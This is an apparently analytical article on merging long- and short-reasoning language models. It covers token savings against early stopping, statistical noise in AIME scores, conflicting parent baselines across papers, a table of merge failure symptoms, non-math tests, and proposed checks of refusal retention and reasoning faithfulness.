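One MATH500 problem in the DAMI paper shows why early stopping can save fewer tokens than merging. The problem gives a cylinder's volume and asks for its height. The long-reasoning model wrote 2,846 tokens, the early-stopping method DEER stopped it after 1,188, and a merge at λ = 0.4 needed only 351. All three gave the correct answer, 5. DEER can remove only what comes after its stopping point, while a merge can make the whole solution more direct. This is a single example that the team chose, and a merge at λ = 0.4 would do badly on harder problems.

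Unlike merging, early stopping keeps the original model and doesn't require a second, compatible model. But it needs software that can interrupt generation and read token probabilities, whereas a fixed merge runs like any other model. A fair comparison should count the tokens that early stopping uses for provisional answers and measure the total time per question.

### How much a score can change by chance

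For a model that scores 40% in a single run on AIME, the standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6 / 30) = 0.089

or about 9 points. A 95% confidence interval around that score runs from about 22% to 58%.

Two kinds of chance contribute to the error. The model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, and a different set of 30 problems may suit it better or worse. If p is the model's chance of solving a given problem, N the number of problems and k the number of attempts at each, then

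error² = average of p(1 − p) / (N × k) + variance of p / N

Suppose a model always solves 6 of the 30 problems, solves 12 others half the time and never solves the remaining 12. Its expected score is 40%, with these errors in percentage points:

| Attempts per problem | Error on the same 30 problems | Error including the choice of problems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 | 8.9 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.9 |

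With 64 attempts, we know almost exactly how the model does on this AIME, but little more about how it would do on next year's. Comparing two models on the same problems removes much of the error that comes from the choice of problems, because a hard set usually lowers both scores. Scores from a single run still vary a lot by chance. If ten equally good merges were each run once on this test, the best would typically score about 9 points above its expected score.

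The studies differ widely in how many times they sampled each problem. The Hong Kong researchers made 64 attempts at each AIME problem. Yang and colleagues made four or eight (their paper gives both numbers), and two at each problem in GSM8K and MATH500. They describe their results as significant at p < 0.05 in a note that doesn't name the test or the models they compared. The Huawei study mentions no repeated sampling, and all its AIME scores are consistent with a single attempt at each problem. The LHM paper used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Repeat runs then give the same answers, so the score looks stable even though a small change in the prompt could alter it. DeepSeek avoids greedy decoding in its own tests because it makes long responses more repetitive.

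For single runs, it helps to count the problems that only one of the two models solved. In the Huawei results, the TIES model solved ten AIME problems and the long-reasoning model seven. The most favourable case for TIES is that it solved the same seven plus three more. Even then, if the models were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same model one time in four. On OlympiadBench's 675 problems, however, TIES scored 8 points lower, about three times the standard error of that difference. The study therefore gives stronger evidence that TIES lowers accuracy on hard mathematics than that it raises it.

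Even in an average of six tests, an error of 5.8 points on AIME shifts the result by about one point. The Huawei researchers report changes of that size when they vary α by 0.1 or use only 10 or 20 calibration examples. They conclude that merging is sensitive to both, but some of the changes may be AIME noise.

Detecting a small loss in accuracy takes many questions. If a merge and its parent disagree on 10% of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(0.1/n). About 1,000 questions bring this down to one point, which is enough to detect a two-point loss. MATH500 alone is too small for this, but GSM8K and MATH500 together are large enough.

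### When papers disagree about the same parent

Two of the main papers report different scores for both unmerged parents at 1.5B, although these should be the easiest results to reproduce. Each cell gives accuracy and average token count.

| Model and test | Huawei study | LHM paper |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, GSM8K | 76.8, 2,744 | 82.4, 2,123 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, MATH500 | 69.6, 4,510 | 77.9, 4,142 |
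| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 20.0, 8,952 | 30.0, 8,814 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.9, 118 | 75.2, 823 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH500 | 36.2, 411 | 62.8, 1,102 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 0.0, 865 | 6.7, 1,215 |

The AIME difference for the long-reasoning model is three problems, so it could easily be chance. The 8.3-point gap on MATH500 is about three standard errors, so it probably comes from the test setup. DeepSeek's own MATH500 figure is 83.9%, higher than both papers' scores. AIME responses average nearly 9,000 tokens in both papers, which suggests that both capped responses at about 10,000 tokens.

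The short-reasoning parent differs even more, by 26.6 points on MATH500. The Huawei researchers gave it worked examples in the prompt, while the LHM tests used none. Examples show a pretrained model where an answer ends, which explains the short responses, but it is odd that accuracy was also lower. At 7B the examples seem to have helped. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 88.9% on GSM8K with 130 tokens in the Huawei tests, but only 55.3% with 1,007 tokens in Yang and colleagues' tests. The 7B task arithmetic merge improves on its short-reasoning parent on GSM8K either barely or by 35 points, depending on which of the two scores is used for the parent.

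A merged model's score is more informative when compared with its parents' scores in the same setup. Task arithmetic at 1.5B scores 62.6% on MATH500 in the Huawei study and 71.2% in the LHM paper, but it falls below the long-reasoning parent by similar amounts, 7.0 and 6.7 points respectively. The LHM paper's tables are inconsistent, which is a reason not to rely heavily on this agreement.

Token savings agree much less closely. The same merge cuts MATH500 responses by 64% in the Huawei study and by 44% in the LHM paper. Even the long-reasoning parent's response length can differ by a factor of two. On MATH500, the 7B model averages 2,826 tokens in the Huawei study and 5,881 in the DAMI paper, with accuracies only 1.4 points apart. A few runaway responses could account for this. If one response in seven continued to a cap of 32,768 tokens in one test but stopped at 10,240 in the other, the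 averages would differ by about 3,200 tokens. Any method that prevents runaways can therefore show larger savings in a test with a higher cap.

Evaluators should run both parents again instead of copying their scores from a paper. They should give each parent the prompt that suits it best, and report the prompt and cap used for the merge. If the long-reasoning parent scores far below its developer's figure, they should fix the setup before comparing anything with that parent.

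### Signs that a merge has gone wrong

An average score doesn't show how a merge fails. The table lists symptoms seen in published merges and their proposed causes. Most of these causes are only plausible explanations, because few of the studies tested them.

| Sign | Example | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short responses without think tags, and low scores on hard questions | TIES on the 7B pair: 1,739 tokens and 16.7% on AIME 2024 (Yang and colleagues) | Too little of the long-reasoning model | Raise λ |
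| Long responses without a closing tag | Plain average of the 7B pair: 15,330 tokens, no tags and 20.0% on AIME 2024 (Yang and colleagues) | The merge reasons at length but hasn't picked up the habit of closing its reasoning | Raise λ, and look for another marker where the tag belongs |
| Endless output on easy questions | Plain average at 1.5B: 3,429 tokens and 26.6% on GSM8K (Huawei study) | The parents don't mix well at this λ | Try another λ or method, then another partner |
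| Reflective phrases without correction | The same merge: "wait" or a similar phrase in 774 of 1,319 responses (Huawei study) | The merge imitates checking, or its reasoning has already failed | Compare the answer before and after each check |
| Broken instruction following | Task arithmetic on Qwen3-4B: 8,116 tokens and 39.0% on IFEval (Hong Kong study) | Scaling factors that don't add up to 1, or stray reasoning in the answer | Use interpolation, and read the raw output |
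| Very short responses that fail on easy questions but not on hard ones | R1-32B averaged with QwQ-32B: 495 tokens and 47.7% on GSM8K, but 50.0% on AIME (Huawei study) | Mismatched chat formats or stopping too early | Try both parents' chat templates |
| Output that the scoring program can't read | DARE with TIES on star ratings (Le and colleagues) | Damage to the model's output format | Count unreadable responses as wrong |

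One test for failed reflection extracts the model's provisional answer before and after each phrase like "wait" and sorts the pairs into four groups: wrong to right, right to wrong, unchanged and correct, and unchanged and wrong. Counting the phrases alone is not enough to identify the failure. Useful checking produces more changes from wrong to right than the reverse. A merged model that keeps returning to the same wrong answer still uses the wording of reflection without getting the benefit. Reading 20 or 30 responses is usually enough to tell whether the full count is worth doing.

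### Tests outside mathematics

Most merging papers test only mathematics, where a program can find and check a final number. On IFEval, the Qwen3-4B merges in the middle of the range follow instructions worse than either parent, a problem that did not show up on AIME. Anyone who plans to use a merge for summaries, customer questions or code should test it on those tasks.

The recommender tests by Le and colleagues show that even the choice of metric matters. On Amazon Music, task arithmetic raised the mean absolute error from 0.543 to 0.561 stars but lowered the root-mean-square error, which penalises large errors more heavily, from 0.851 to 0.827. Five of the seven other standard merges showed the same pattern. The merged models seem to make fewer large errors and more small ones, which would happen if they avoided extreme ratings. The confidence intervals overlap, so the evidence for any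 one merge is weak, but the pattern would not have been visible with only one of these metrics.

They also calculated errors only for responses that their program could read. Nearly all responses were readable, except those from DARE with TIES. If the unreadable ones were for difficult users or items, leaving them out makes that merge look better than it is.

REAM did less well on a larger model. On Yelp, with a pair of models based on Qwen2.5-7B, it cut output by 14% but raised the mean absolute error from 0.763 to 0.791. At 3B, it had slightly reduced the error. A merging recipe therefore needs a new test at each model size, even on the same task.

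### Safety and faithful reasoning

No long-to-short merging study appears to have measured whether a merged model still refuses harmful requests. Even if both parents refuse them, the merged model may not. Both Qwen3-4B parents score above 83% on IFEval, but a plain average of their weights scores 68.8%, and refusals could weaken in the same way. The DeepSeek 7B pair raises another concern because its short-reasoning parent is a pretrained model that may have had little or no safety training.

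A basic check is to give both parents and the merge a few hundred harmful requests, along with similarly worded harmless ones to test whether the merge refuses too much. Even with zero failures on 300 requests, the true failure rate could be up to about 1%. Reading the reasoning as well as the final answer is important because a model could write out dangerous instructions in its reasoning and then refuse. If a merge omits the tag that closes its reasoning, software that normally hides the reasoning may show all of it to the user.

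No study seems to have tested whether merging makes the written reasoning a less faithful account of how the model reaches its answer. A shorter chain of thought could leave out only repetition, or it could leave out steps that the model still carries out internally. Measuring accuracy and length would not distinguish these two cases.

Le and colleagues use the term "decision faithfulness" narrowly, for the attention score by which REAM rates each head's link to the conclusion in the long-reasoning parent. High attention to a passage doesn't prove that the passage determined the answer, and the score doesn't measure the finished merge. Leaving it out of the method also made little difference to accuracy. The mean absolute error rose by 0.0002 on Amazon Music and fell by 0.002 on Yelp.

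Another of their experiments would be a better starting point. They replaced one part of the parent's reasoning at a time with filler text of the same length and measured how much the probabilities of the possible ratings changed. Replacing the analysis of how well user and item match changed them 3.3 to 5.1 times as much as replacing the analysis of the user or the item. The parent's rating therefore does depend on that part of its reasoning. The same test on a merged model would take four steps:

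1. Save the merge's reasoning for a few hundred questions, and do the same for the long-reasoning parent.
2. Replace one step at a time with filler, or change a number in it, and have the model continue to an answer.
3. Record how often the answer changes.
4. Compare the merge with its parent on questions that both answered correctly.

If altering a step in the written reasoning changes the merged model's answers much less often than the parent's, the merged model's reasoning probably has less influence on its answers. However, the parent may repeat a result several times, which can let it recover when only one copy is altered. Altering every copy would make the comparison fairer.
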